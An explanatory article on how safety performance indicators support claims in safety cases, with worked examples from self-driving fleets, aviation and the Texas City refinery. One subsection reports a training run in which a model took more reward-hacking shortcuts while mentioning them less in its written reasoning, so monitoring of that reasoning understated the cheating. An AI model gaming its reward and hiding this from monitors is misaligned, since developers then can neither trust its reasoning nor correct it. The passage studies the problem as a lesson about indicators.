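# Making the Argument Behind a Safety Metric Explicit: Claims, Defeaters and Challenge Claims

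## Safety cases, safety indicators and why the argument between them needs challenging

A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular environment. Companies in rail, aviation, nuclear power, oil and gas, medicine, defence and self-driving cars write safety cases. Once a system is running, its operator usually also monitors safety performance indicators. These are metrics with thresholds, such as missed pedestrian detections per thousand miles, and each one is tied to a particular statement in the safety case. A good reading is evidence of safety only if the reasoning that connects it to that statement is sound. Safety engineers have begun to write that reasoning down and look for ways it could be wrong.

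*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Each led to calls for operators to argue explicitly that their installations were safe.

### How engineers build and draw a safety case

The statements in a safety case are claims, sentences that are either true or false. The top claim ("this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads") is too broad to test, so the author splits it into narrower claims, and splits those again, until evidence such as a test report can support each of the lowest claims.

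Engineers most often draw the resulting tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference document is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in Britain. GSN diagrams mainly use four kinds of box. The example below takes its goal and strategy from Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update*; the context and the test report are illustrative additions.

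| Box | Shape | Purpose | Text in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The vehicle avoids pedestrians |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Fixes how to read the claim | City streets with limits up to 30 mph |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Describes the step from a claim to narrower claims | Detect each pedestrian and manoeuvre to avoid them |
| Solution | Circle | Points to evidence | Report on track and simulation tests |

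A solid-headed arrow from the goal to the strategy means that the strategy supports the goal. A hollow-headed arrow runs from the goal to its context. In GSN a strategy cannot rest directly on evidence, so a full drawing needs further goals in between. Koopman supplies three: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around them, and it stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each of these goals points to its own circle of evidence. Authors can also add an assumption (an oval marked A), which they deliberately leave unsupported, or a justification (an oval marked J), which gives their reason for a claim or strategy. A hollow diamond under a goal means that nobody has argued for that goal yet.

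Drawing such a diagram asserts that the broader claim is true if the narrower ones are, but does not make this so, as the GSN standard states explicitly. A reader could accept all three of Koopman's narrower claims and still ask whether the car stops in time when a child runs out from behind a parked van, because none of the claims refers to time.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked out a vocabulary for such gaps in the 1950s, and his work heavily influenced the early development of GSN. His model has six parts, which Hawkins sets out. Applied to the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians, with an invented test, they are:

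- Data, the evidence for the claim: the car detected 9,990 of 10,000 staged pedestrians.
- Claim, the conclusion: the car detects pedestrians on the streets where it will drive.
- Warrant, the reason why the data support the claim: staged pedestrians look and move like real ones in the respects that matter to the sensors.
- Backing, the evidence for the warrant: a comparison of the staged scenes with recordings from real streets.
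- Rebuttal, a circumstance in which the claim might not hold: heavy rain, or a person lying in the road.
- Qualifier, the strength of the conclusion: "almost always", or a probability.

Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more or less probable without proving it. They therefore depend heavily on the warrant, which is easy to leave out of a GSN diagram. The strategy box comes closest to holding the warrant, but it is optional and sits only between goals. Where a goal rests directly on evidence, the reason for trusting the link has no box unless the author adds one. The 2021 version of the standard partly fixed this by introducing assurance claim points, which mark an element or link and lead to a separate argument for confidence in it. It also added symbols for objections.

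### What counts as a safety performance indicator

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, ties safety performance indicators to the safety case. In 2021 its definition covered any performance metric specifically related to safety, and developers tended to apply the label to figures that had little to do with safety. That year the safety engineer Philip Koopman proposed a tighter definition on his Safe Autonomy blog, in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, and credited the wording largely to his colleague Aaron Kane. It defines an indicator as a metric, supported by measured evidence, that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the same wording as UL 4600's own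 definition.

Conditioning a claim means making its standing depend on an indicator's reading. The indicator supports the claim while the reading stays on the right side of the threshold. A reading on the wrong side is a violation and counts as showing that the claim is false.

A metric therefore needs both a threshold and a claim to be a safety performance indicator. Without a threshold, there is no way to judge whether a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians is good enough or far too poor, which depends on what the other sensors detect. Koopman's example of a metric without a claim is smoothness in corners, an ordinary key performance indicator for passenger comfort. Jerky steering may or may not be associated with crashes in a particular vehicle, and smoothness remains a comfort metric until someone makes that connection in the safety case.

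Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, take the indicator apart more finely. Working at NASA's Ames Research Center on aircraft that taxi themselves, they distinguish four things. A measure is something directly observable. A metric is a value computed from measures. A threshold is the target that the metric should or should not reach, and the exposure is the amount of operation over which to apply it, either a length of time or a number of events. One of their indicators reads:

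opLatRwyEx ≤ 1 in 10⁶ taxi operations

The metric on the left counts the times an aircraft runs off the side of a runway, the threshold is 1, and the exposure is a million taxi operations. Together they restate a safety target of one such event per million operations in a form that an operator can check. For a self-driving fleet, the measures might be logged missed detections and odometer readings. The metric could then be the number of misses, with a threshold of two and an exposure of a thousand miles. A reading can't be interpreted without the exposure, because two misses in ten miles is a much higher rate than two in ten thousand.

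Indicators also differ in timing. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened, such as a self-driving fleet's collisions per million miles. A leading indicator is meant to warn of harm before it happens, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor channel in the same fleet failed to detect. Most of these failures hurt nobody, because another sensor detects the person or the car has room to spare.

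UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because the operator would have to wait for crashes. *Outcome reporting*, a study by the British transport consultancy TRL of how to monitor automated vehicles, also found a single measure drawn from traffic safety statistics insufficient and recommended using both leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators also yield far more data, but they need a longer argument. A collision is itself the harm, while a missed detection bears on safety only if missed detections forecast collisions, and someone has to show that they do. UL 4600 therefore recommends that developers compare predictions from their leading metrics with the outcomes later recorded by lagging ones, and recalibrate.

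### What the standard and the law require

The third edition of UL 4600 is the current one. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced it in March 2023, and the catalogue entry in ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists it as the most recent. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an April 2026 committee meeting on proposed changes, including an annex with an example safety case. A developer who follows the third edition must build indicators into the safety case, collect data on violations and use it to improve the product, and consider with every software update whether the indicators also need updating.

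Binding rules have moved in the same direction. In June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems over the whole life of the driving system (UN News, 2026). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers also need a documented safety case and a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment. The January draft did not prescribe a single bright-line performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Much therefore depends on the quality of the manufacturer's argument. However, the GlobalAutoRegs summary lists the safety case and the monitoring as separate duties and does not include UL 4600's stricter practice of attaching each threshold to a particular claim.

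The rules exist in two versions because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to that agreement is expected to begin bringing the text into its own law, but may decline if it gives notice of its reasons.

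Elsewhere the connection between monitoring and the safety case varies in strength:

- In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission last consolidated in March 2026, requires makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system and to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities.
- British proposals make the connection most directly. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes a monitoring phase whose purpose is to validate the assumptions in the safety case with data from the road. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework* would have operators write their monitoring duties into a "Deployment Safety Case". Both are recommendations, not law.
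- In the United States, the federal road safety agency NHTSA collects incident reports on automated vehicles, and in 2026 it sought to renew that scheme with streamlined requirements. A federal duty to produce a safety case is still under discussion: in October 2026 NHTSA put a paper before the UN working group that lists safety cases and data monitoring among its "potential chapters".

### The missing step

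UL 4600 and related literature offer developers many safety indicators. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen companies and German universities, noticed that the reason these indicators contribute to safety is "often left implicit".

Missed pedestrian detections per thousand miles is a metric whose supporting argument can go largely unstated. The measured rate is the data, and the claim is that the car detects pedestrians well enough to avoid them. The warrant connecting the two depends on three assumptions. The first is that misses are identified, although a car that fails to see a person does not automatically log the failure. The second is that future driving will resemble the driving in which the rate was measured. The third is that the threshold is based on an estimate of how many misses the other sensors and the brakes can compensate for. If nobody has written these assumptions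 down, an engineer who doubts one has no specific statement to challenge.

The gap widens when a developer relies on a set of indicators. Ratiu and colleagues ask whether the set covers enough of the safety case, whether the operator's response to violations is enough to prevent losses, and how to check that the set works. To answer these questions, they write out the argument for relying on indicators and search it for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. They express these doubts as challenge claims, statements that would undermine a named part of the argument if they were true.

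Good readings can help hide a problem. Denney and Pai give a hypothetical example of what aviation safety specialists call practical drift. An airport wants aircraft off the runway faster, so the operator lets self-taxiing aircraft stray a little further from the centreline before the automatic steering disengages. Nothing bad happens, so the operator loosens another protection, and then another. The count of runway excursions stays at zero while the risk climbs above the level that the regulator approved. Each step is an ordinary trade between safety and throughput that nobody involved would see as a violation.

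### Why practitioners want objections on the record

Safety cases can give false comfort too. The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the people who prepared its safety case had worked with proper skill, care and attention. The safety case missed the key dangers and was, in his words, "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He urged the industry to treat safety cases as a way of managing risk and to stop assuming safety from the outset.

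Nancy Leveson, an American researcher on system safety, has criticised the method more broadly. Hawkins groups her objections under three headings. The first is confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for a conclusion already reached and overlooking evidence against it. A safety case encourages this by opening with the claim that the system is safe. The second is after-the-fact assurance, which means writing the safety case after development has finished, when it can no longer change the design. The third is the paperwork exercise, in which a team produces the document only because somebody requires it and then does not use it. These faults reinforce each other. For example, a team that starts late is under pressure to show that the finished product is safe, which gives it a strong incentive not to look for problems.

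How common all this is remains uncertain. Haddon-Cave examined one aircraft, and Hawkins calls the general standard of practice mixed but gives no count. Haddon-Cave's finding is also partly evidence for safety cases, since he thought that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins concludes that the method should be used better, not replaced. He disagrees with colleagues who look to new notations and more automation, and argues that the existing notations, built on Toulmin's model, already provide what a good safety case needs.

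His remedy is for the people writing the argument to stop after each round of splitting claims and look for ways it could be wrong before they go any deeper. In his worked example, an insulin pump, he treats the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" as a proposition to test. The example illustrates the method but does not show that it catches more errors than the usual practice. The GSN standard similarly calls critical evaluation essential during writing, approval and maintenance, as a way to remove bias, and it particularly recommends doing this as a dialectic, an exchange of argument and counter-argument.

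If a team has that exchange only in a meeting, there may be no record of it. Writing the objection into the safety case preserves it for the next reviewer, who may know something the first did not. It also gives the operator something to measure. If the objection is that real pedestrians move differently from the staged ones in the tests, the fleet can record real pedestrians to find out whether they do.

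## What a single indicator says about a safety claim

Operators often have an indicator's readings before they have an argument about what those readings show. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls this the "evidence without argument" problem, in which a project gives a regulator a collection of safety reports without coherently explaining what they demonstrate. The standard also gives a method for fixing this, which starts from the evidence and builds the argument upwards until it reaches a claim already in the safety case.

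### Building upwards from the log

The method has seven steps. The table shows the working group's example, a fault tree analysis, alongside an invented log of missed pedestrian detections. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a hazard, and engineers use it to estimate how often the hazard will occur. In the invented example, the fleet's operator has set a threshold of two misses per thousand miles.

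| Step | Fault tree example | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the evidence | Fault tree analysis | The fleet's detection log for June |
| 2. State what the evidence asserts | The rate of hazardous failures is 10⁻⁵ per hour | The log shows 120 misses in 100,000 miles, or 1.2 per thousand |
| 3. Add higher claims | The system meets its failure rate requirement | The car meets its requirement for detecting pedestrians |
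| 4. Name the strategy | Argue over the product and the process of analysis | Argue from recorded misses to future misses |
| 5. Add context | Requirement specification | Definition of a miss, streets, software version, threshold |
| 6. Check back down | Were the analysts competent? Could one cause produce several failures? | Does the log catch every miss? Will July resemble June? |
| 7. Join to a known claim | The system is acceptably safe in its environment | The vehicle avoids pedestrians |

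Step 2 is a claim about the log, and simple division can confirm that the log shows 1.2 misses per thousand miles. Checking that the car misses 1.2 pedestrians per thousand miles requires more than the log. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against jumping too quickly from a statement like step 2 to the top goal, and against manipulating evidence to support a claim that it does not directly bear on. It recommends the method only to people with experience of GSN, because finding the right claims takes considerable skill and intuition.

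Step 6 makes the hidden reasoning explicit. Each time the author adds a claim, they check whether the material below is enough to support it. In the fault tree example, this check could reveal that the argument also needs competent analysts, or evidence that no single cause could trigger several failures at once. For the detection log, it reveals four further claims, and if any of them is false, the reading no longer supports the conclusion.

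### Four claims between the log and a safe street

One is that the operator has counted the misses correctly. The car does not log its own failures, so the count depends on a reference, such as a second sensor or people who review the recordings. If the reference finds only half of the misses, the true rate is 2.4 per thousand miles and the car is over its threshold. A second sensor also has to fail independently of the first. If low sun blinds two cameras at the same moment, neither registers the person and the miss goes unrecorded, which is the same common-cause problem as in the fault tree.

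The miles must also be representative. Suppose the fleet drove 90,000 of its 100,000 miles on motorways, where almost nobody walks, and made all 120 misses on the other 10,000 miles, in the city. The city rate is then 12 per thousand miles, six times the threshold. The operator could halve the overall figure by adding another 100,000 motorway miles, without the cars getting any better at seeing people.

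The threshold also has to match the requirement. An engineer may well have written the requirement per pedestrian, so that the car must detect 999 of every 1,000 people it encounters. Two misses per thousand miles satisfies that requirement if the car encounters 2,000 people over that distance. If it encounters only 500, the same two misses amount to one person in 250, which is four times the rate the requirement allows, but the indicator's reading is still good.

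Finally, meeting the requirement has to keep people from harm. A car at 30 mph that loses sight of someone for a tenth of a second travels a little over a metre in that time. If it loses them for two seconds, it travels about 27 metres, but the log counts each lapse as one miss. Comparing misses with later outcomes, as UL 4600 recommends, would test whether the threshold of two is strict enough, but only once there are enough collisions or near misses to compare.

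Sometimes the check will show that the evidence falls short. The log may be incomplete, come from an earlier software version, or depend on assumptions that no longer hold. The working group advises being honest about the limits and narrowing the claim, for example to "city streets in daylight, with the June software". The author then has to revise every higher claim that relied on the broader wording. The working group also advises supporting a claim with more than one piece of evidence where a weakness in a single piece could undermine it.

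### What the evidence measures and what it is useful for

Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building assurance cases, makes this separation a routine part of the argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends placing two claims above each piece of evidence. The lower claim is about "something measured" and describes what the evidence is. The upper claim is about "something useful" and describes what the evidence means for the system. A separate step connects the two and needs its own justification. In the pedestrian example, the log measures recorded misses, while the operator needs to know how often the car will fail to see people in a way that could hurt them. The four claims above are the justification for moving from the first to the second.

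Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the Second World War to show how an indicator can mislead. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would best help its planes survive, and it had counts of bullet holes from planes that had returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot, the fuel system 1.55 and the engine 1.11. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that these figures came only from planes that had survived, so they measured damage but not its effect on survival. A plane could take many hits to the fuselage and still get home, while planes with heavy damage to the engine probably had not. The best place for armour was therefore where the returning planes had the fewest holes, rather than the fuselage, as the counts had seemed to suggest.

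A detection log that finds misses by comparing sensors has the same flaw, because it contains only pedestrians whom at least one sensor detected. It leaves out anyone whom every sensor missed, just as the count of bullet holes left out planes that crashed, and those misses are also the most likely to end in a collision.

### Why a violation weighs more than a quiet reading

By definition, a violation falsifies the claim, but Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays on the right side of the threshold. The reasoning behind an indicator is that if the claim is true, the reading will be good. A good reading does not establish the claim, because something else may have produced it, such as a faulty log or a month of easy conditions. Ratiu and colleagues describe an indicator as an "under-specified estimate of a claim's negation", meaning that it catches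 only some of the ways in which the claim could be false.

How decisive a violation is depends on the wording of the claim. If the claim is that the car misses no more than two pedestrians in any thousand miles, a single thousand-mile stretch with three misses refutes it. If the claim is that the car misses no more than two per thousand miles on average, one such stretch does not refute it, because a car that averages one miss per thousand miles will still have three or more in about 8% of stretches if misses occur at random. The violation is then counter-evidence, which *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) defines as evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support. Counter-evidence can be strong without being conclusive, and the number of false alarms an operator will tolerate affects where to set the threshold.

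A formula from wartime codebreaking puts a number on this difference in strength. Bloomfield and Rushby credit it to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For a claim C and evidence E, Good's measure of the weight of evidence is:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is positive when the evidence favours the claim, negative when it counts against the claim, and zero when the evidence is equally likely either way.

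Suppose the operator checks for a threshold violation every thousand miles. The probability of finding no violation is 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.60 if it is false. Random misses would produce roughly these figures if a good car averaged 0.44 misses per thousand miles and a bad car averaged 2.3. The bad car would therefore show no violation in 60% of checks, even though its average is over the limit.

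| Reading | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Good's measure (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 | +0.22 |
| Violation | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1/40 | −1.60 |

A quiet reading multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.65, while a violation divides them by 40. The weight of a reading is the logarithm of its factor, so the weights of independent readings add up, and it takes eight quiet readings to outweigh one violation.

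Independence is a strong assumption here, because if the reference sensor has failed, every later reading will be quiet whatever the car does. Bloomfield and Rushby show that new evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the existing evidence alone but unsurprising if the claim is true. After fifty quiet readings, another one is expected, so it adds little. The operator would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a staged test in which dummies move out from behind parked vans.

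The 0.60 is the hardest number to estimate, because someone has to suppose that the car is unsafe and work out what the log would look like. Bloomfield and Rushby value Good's formula partly because it makes assessors consider this contrary view. They prefer explicit estimates but do not require them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, does not recommend numerical values in most cases and treats rough grades of low, medium and high as useful enough.

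Rough grades are enough to identify worthless evidence. If the log cannot record a miss, it will show no misses whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the measure is zero. In a similar example from *Assurance 2.0*, assessors know nothing about the quality of the requirements or of the oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed. The evidence then scores zero on a related measure, and the manifesto concludes that it has no value.

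A reading can also look favourable but count against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example of Good's about the claim that all ravens are black. One possible world has 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour and a million other birds. A second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone who does not know which world they are in picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This was about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false, so the pick counts against the claim.

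A detection log can mislead in a similar way. If a fleet that normally records about 120 misses a month suddenly records none, it is much more likely that a reference sensor has broken than that the cars' detection has become perfect. The operator should then treat the zero as a fault report.

### How many clean miles a claim needs

Some indicators count events so rare that the operator may see none for years. How much a clean record shows depends on its length. Let the true rate be r events per mile, and assume that the rate is constant and that events occur independently of one another. The probability of a clean record over n miles is then:

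P(no events) = e^(−rn)

To find a 95% upper bound on the rate, look for the value of r at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05, which is very nearly 3. The bound is therefore:

r ≈ 3/n

At any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least one event more than 95% of the time.

Suppose the claim is that a certain kind of serious event happens less than once in 10 million miles. A fleet that has driven 5 million miles without one is still far from proving it, because the upper bound on the rate is three in 5 million, or six in 10 million, which is six times the limit. The fleet needs to drive about 30 million miles without one to bring the bound down to one in 10 million.

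| Clean miles | 95% upper bound, per 10 million miles | Chance of this record if the true rate is twice the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 37% |
| 10 million | 3 | 14% |
| 30 million | 1 | 0.2% |

Good's measure gives a similar result. A car whose rate is exactly at the limit has a 61% chance of driving 5 million clean miles, compared with 37% for a car at twice the limit. A clean record over that distance therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.65. Over 30 million miles, the factor is 20.

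The test is also hard for good cars to pass. A car whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million miles without an event. If one event does occur, the mileage needed to support the same claim rises to about 47 million. To prove the claim with event-free miles alone, a developer therefore needs either a car much safer than the claim requires or a very large fleet.

The calculation also assumes a complete count, representative miles and an unchanged car. If a software update changes how the car detects people, the miles before the update are evidence about a different version. The operator must either start counting again or argue that the change did not affect the rate.

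### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel set up by BP and led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that before the accident BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety at its American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). These rates had been improving, and BP mistakenly took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

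This reading depended on the unstated claim that a refinery where fewer workers get hurt is also less likely to explode. Bowman (2007), a member of the panel, distinguished the two kinds of hazard for Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*. He said that personal safety hazards lead to slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mainly affect one worker at a time, while process safety means preventing leaks, excessive pressure, corrosion and similar conditions that can cause fires and explosions. A campaign for handrails and careful driving could reduce injuries whether or not anyone inspected the pipes. An improving injury rate would therefore be almost as likely at a refinery with dangerous pipes as at one with sound pipes, so it would carry very little weight by Good's measure.

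The panel accepted that personal safety at BP had improved significantly, so the injury figures were not themselves the problem. But it also found weaknesses in counting and reporting, and thought that BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses. BP also combined the figures as they moved up the company, so formal reports to the head of refining no longer showed each refinery separately. The average could hide poor safety at one refinery, much as the motorway miles hid performance on city streets.

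A better indicator might not have been enough to correct BP's view. BP already tracked some metrics relevant to process safety, but the panel concluded that the company apparently "did not understand or accept" what they showed about the risk of a major accident. The panel also warned that time without a process accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well" and can encourage complacency.

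The panel's report is strong evidence that BP misread the metric. It does not establish that a correct reading would have prevented the explosion, because the panel was instructed not to assign blame or duplicate the search for root causes. The panel also noted that BP was not alone in using injury rates this way.

### Shortcuts that an AI model stopped mentioning

An indicator can also stop supporting a claim when someone acts on the indicator. This can happen with AI models, to which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0's weighing of evidence. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can search this text for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly.

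*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who watched only the terms would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

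A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% was. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the associated features did, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the fall in shortcut-related language came from a change in how the model wrote about its work rather than what it did.

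The unstated claim was that a model's tendency to mention its shortcuts would stay the same, but the penalty appears to have changed it. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the mentions stayed roughly constant throughout training. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The features of the solutions are also only an indicator, and using them requires a further claim that they reliably accompany shortcuts. But they gave Google evidence separate from the model's own account, and without it the 61% fall would have looked like an improvement.

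## The argument for relying on a set of indicators, written out

A missed-detection rate bears on one claim in the safety case for a self-driving fleet. The case contains many more, about braking, maps and maintenance for example, so the operator relies on a set of indicators. In 2024 Ratiu and colleagues wrote out the argument for relying on such a set as a tree of numbered goals. The top claim, Goal 1, is that the operator has built its indicators into its safety management system and uses them to keep a given safety case valid throughout the product's life. A safety management system is the set of processes and responsibilities a company uses to control risk.

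Three claims support Goal 1:

- Goal 1.1: the set of indicators is sufficient to deal with the safety case's potential assurance deficits, meaning gaps in argument or evidence that could make its top claim fail.
- Goal 1.2: the operator collects and analyses violations promptly.
- Goal 1.3: an adequate response follows.

Goal 1 depends on all three. Good indicators are of little use if nobody reads the recorded violations, or if engineers read them but don't change the fleet.

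### Enough indicators, in the right places

Goal 1.1 divides into coverage (Goal 1.1.1) and management (Goal 1.1.2). Coverage is hard because an indicator can miss a false claim and the safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim.

Ratiu and colleagues split coverage into three goals. Goal 1.1.1.1 is that there are enough lagging indicators to register every incident, loss and near miss of the vehicle as a whole. These indicators belong near the top of the safety case, where a false claim means people are being hurt or nearly hurt.

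Goal 1.1.1.2 is that the leading indicators predict losses early enough for the operator to react. These indicators fit naturally with claims lower in the safety case, which are about single parts of the vehicle. Such claims fail more often, but their failures do less harm because other safety mechanisms usually stop a fault in one part from causing a collision.

Goal 1.1.1.3 is that indicators sufficiently cover all the important parts of the safety case. Its six sub-goals come from clauses of UL 4600. Three dots beside them in the diagram show that the list is incomplete, and a company can add goals from its own standards or from other literature. The metrics in UL 4600 extend well beyond sensors. For instance, the standard highly recommends metrics for safety culture, so a fleet with an indicator on every camera could still have a gap if nothing measured whether technicians report their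 mistakes.

The management branch covers the upkeep of the indicators. Goal 1.1.2.1 is that the operator continuously monitors them and updates them when the safety case, the system or the environment changes. Goal 1.1.2.2 is that the indicators are under configuration management, which records which version of each component was in use and when. Without that record, an engineer could not tell whether a month's misses came from the old detection software or the new. Three dots mark this branch as incomplete too.

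### Finding out what went wrong, and how quickly

Goal 1.2 also has two branches. Goal 1.2.1 is that violations are collected dependably. The operator has to define what triggers a recording and how the car stores and transmits it, and then build all of this robustly. Ratiu and colleagues leave room for further goals here.

Goal 1.2.2 is that the analysis is comprehensive and timely, with clear responsibilities for the operations, safety and product development teams. The teams treat every violation as a latent defect in the safety case, even if nobody was hurt. After a violation of a lagging indicator, they update their estimate of the risk attached to the claim (Goal 1.2.2.1). After a violation of a leading indicator, they estimate what losses could follow (Goal 1.2.2.2). In both cases they look for the root cause (Goal 1.2.2.3), because they need it to choose an adequate response.

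The last two goals cover evidence that no single violation provides. Under Goal 1.2.2.4, engineers look for trends and correlations that could reveal a change in the vehicle or its surroundings. For example, a slow rise from 0.8 to 1.7 misses per thousand miles stays below a threshold of two but may mean that the sensors are ageing. Under Goal 1.2.2.5, engineers use data from outside the indicators to improve the set.

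How quickly the team must work depends on how much the fleet drives. Suppose a defect causes one collision per million miles on average, and finding its cause takes three weeks. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 21,000 miles in that time, so the chance of a collision is about 2%. A thousand cars cover 2.1 million miles, and the operator should expect about two collisions before the team finishes its analysis. A procedure that satisfies Goal 1.2.2 during a pilot could therefore fail to satisfy it after the fleet expands.

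### Changing the argument, the operation or the car

Goal 1.3 has three branches, and one violation may require all of them. The first, Goal 1.3.1, is to update the safety framework. This includes the safety case (Goal 1.3.1.1), the leading indicators if they gave too little warning (Goal 1.3.1.2), and the lagging indicators if the violation revealed a new hazard (Goal 1.3.1.3).

Goal 1.3.2 is to change how the fleet operates. The operator can shorten maintenance intervals (Goal 1.3.2.2) or restrict driving (Goal 1.3.2.1), and the restriction should be in proportion to the increase in risk. The operator might respond to a modest increase by lowering speeds and to a larger one by setting geofences, which are virtual boundaries that keep the cars out of certain areas. In an extreme case, the operator grounds the fleet.

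Goal 1.3.3 is to change the system, including its software and the data used to train its machine-learning components. This is usually the slowest remedy because a new version needs testing. A restriction can protect people in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues again allow for actions they don't list, both in operations and in the system.

### One violation, from car to fleet

A hypothetical example shows how these goals depend on one another. A fleet drives 20,000 miles a day in a city, and its threshold is two missed detections by the camera per thousand miles. One evening, a car's camera misses a woman stepping off the kerb, but the lidar, a laser scanner, detects her and the car stops.

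| Step | What happens | Claim the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineers have already attached an indicator to the claim that the camera detects pedestrians | 1.1.1.2 and 1.1.1.3: enough warning, and coverage of the important parts |
| 2 | The disagreement between camera and lidar triggers a recording, which the car sends to the operator | 1.2.1: dependable collection |
| 3 | The operator's system files the miss under the car's software version | 1.1.2.2: configuration management |
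| 4 | The day's total reaches 80 misses, or four per thousand miles, which is a violation | 1.2.1: dependable collection across the fleet |
| 5 | The safety team estimates how soon such misses could lead to a collision | 1.2.2.2: timely analysis of leading indicators |
| 6 | Engineers see that the misses began after Monday's update, and weather records show that most occurred in low sun | 1.2.2.4 and 1.2.2.5: trends and other data |
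| 7 | They find that the update changed the camera's exposure setting | 1.2.2.3: root cause |
| 8 | The operator limits the cars to 20 mph when the sun is low | 1.3.2.1: restricted operation |
| 9 | Developers correct the setting and add low-sun scenes to the training data | 1.3.3: updated system |
| 10 | Safety engineers revise the claim about the camera and add an indicator for glare | 1.3.1.1 and 1.3.1.2: updated safety case and leading indicators |

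A failure at step 2 would be the hardest to notice. If the car did not send its recordings, the count would stay low and nobody would have a reason to begin step 5. A failure at step 8 would at least leave a visible violation to pursue. The speed restriction also needs support. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 30 to 20 mph cuts it by more than half, but someone still has to show that the lidar can detect people in time at 20 mph.

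Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, expect many violations early in commercial service to require only recalibration, meaning a correction to the threshold or the assumptions behind it. Their example is an automated truck that is not designed for heavy snow and must stop safely if it meets any. The indicator is the rate at which the truck fails to recognise snowfall. If this rate is too high, engineers may find that the threshold was badly chosen. They may also find that trucks keep driving in conditions they cannot handle, in which case the operator must narrow the permitted conditions or change the sensors, and revise the argument.

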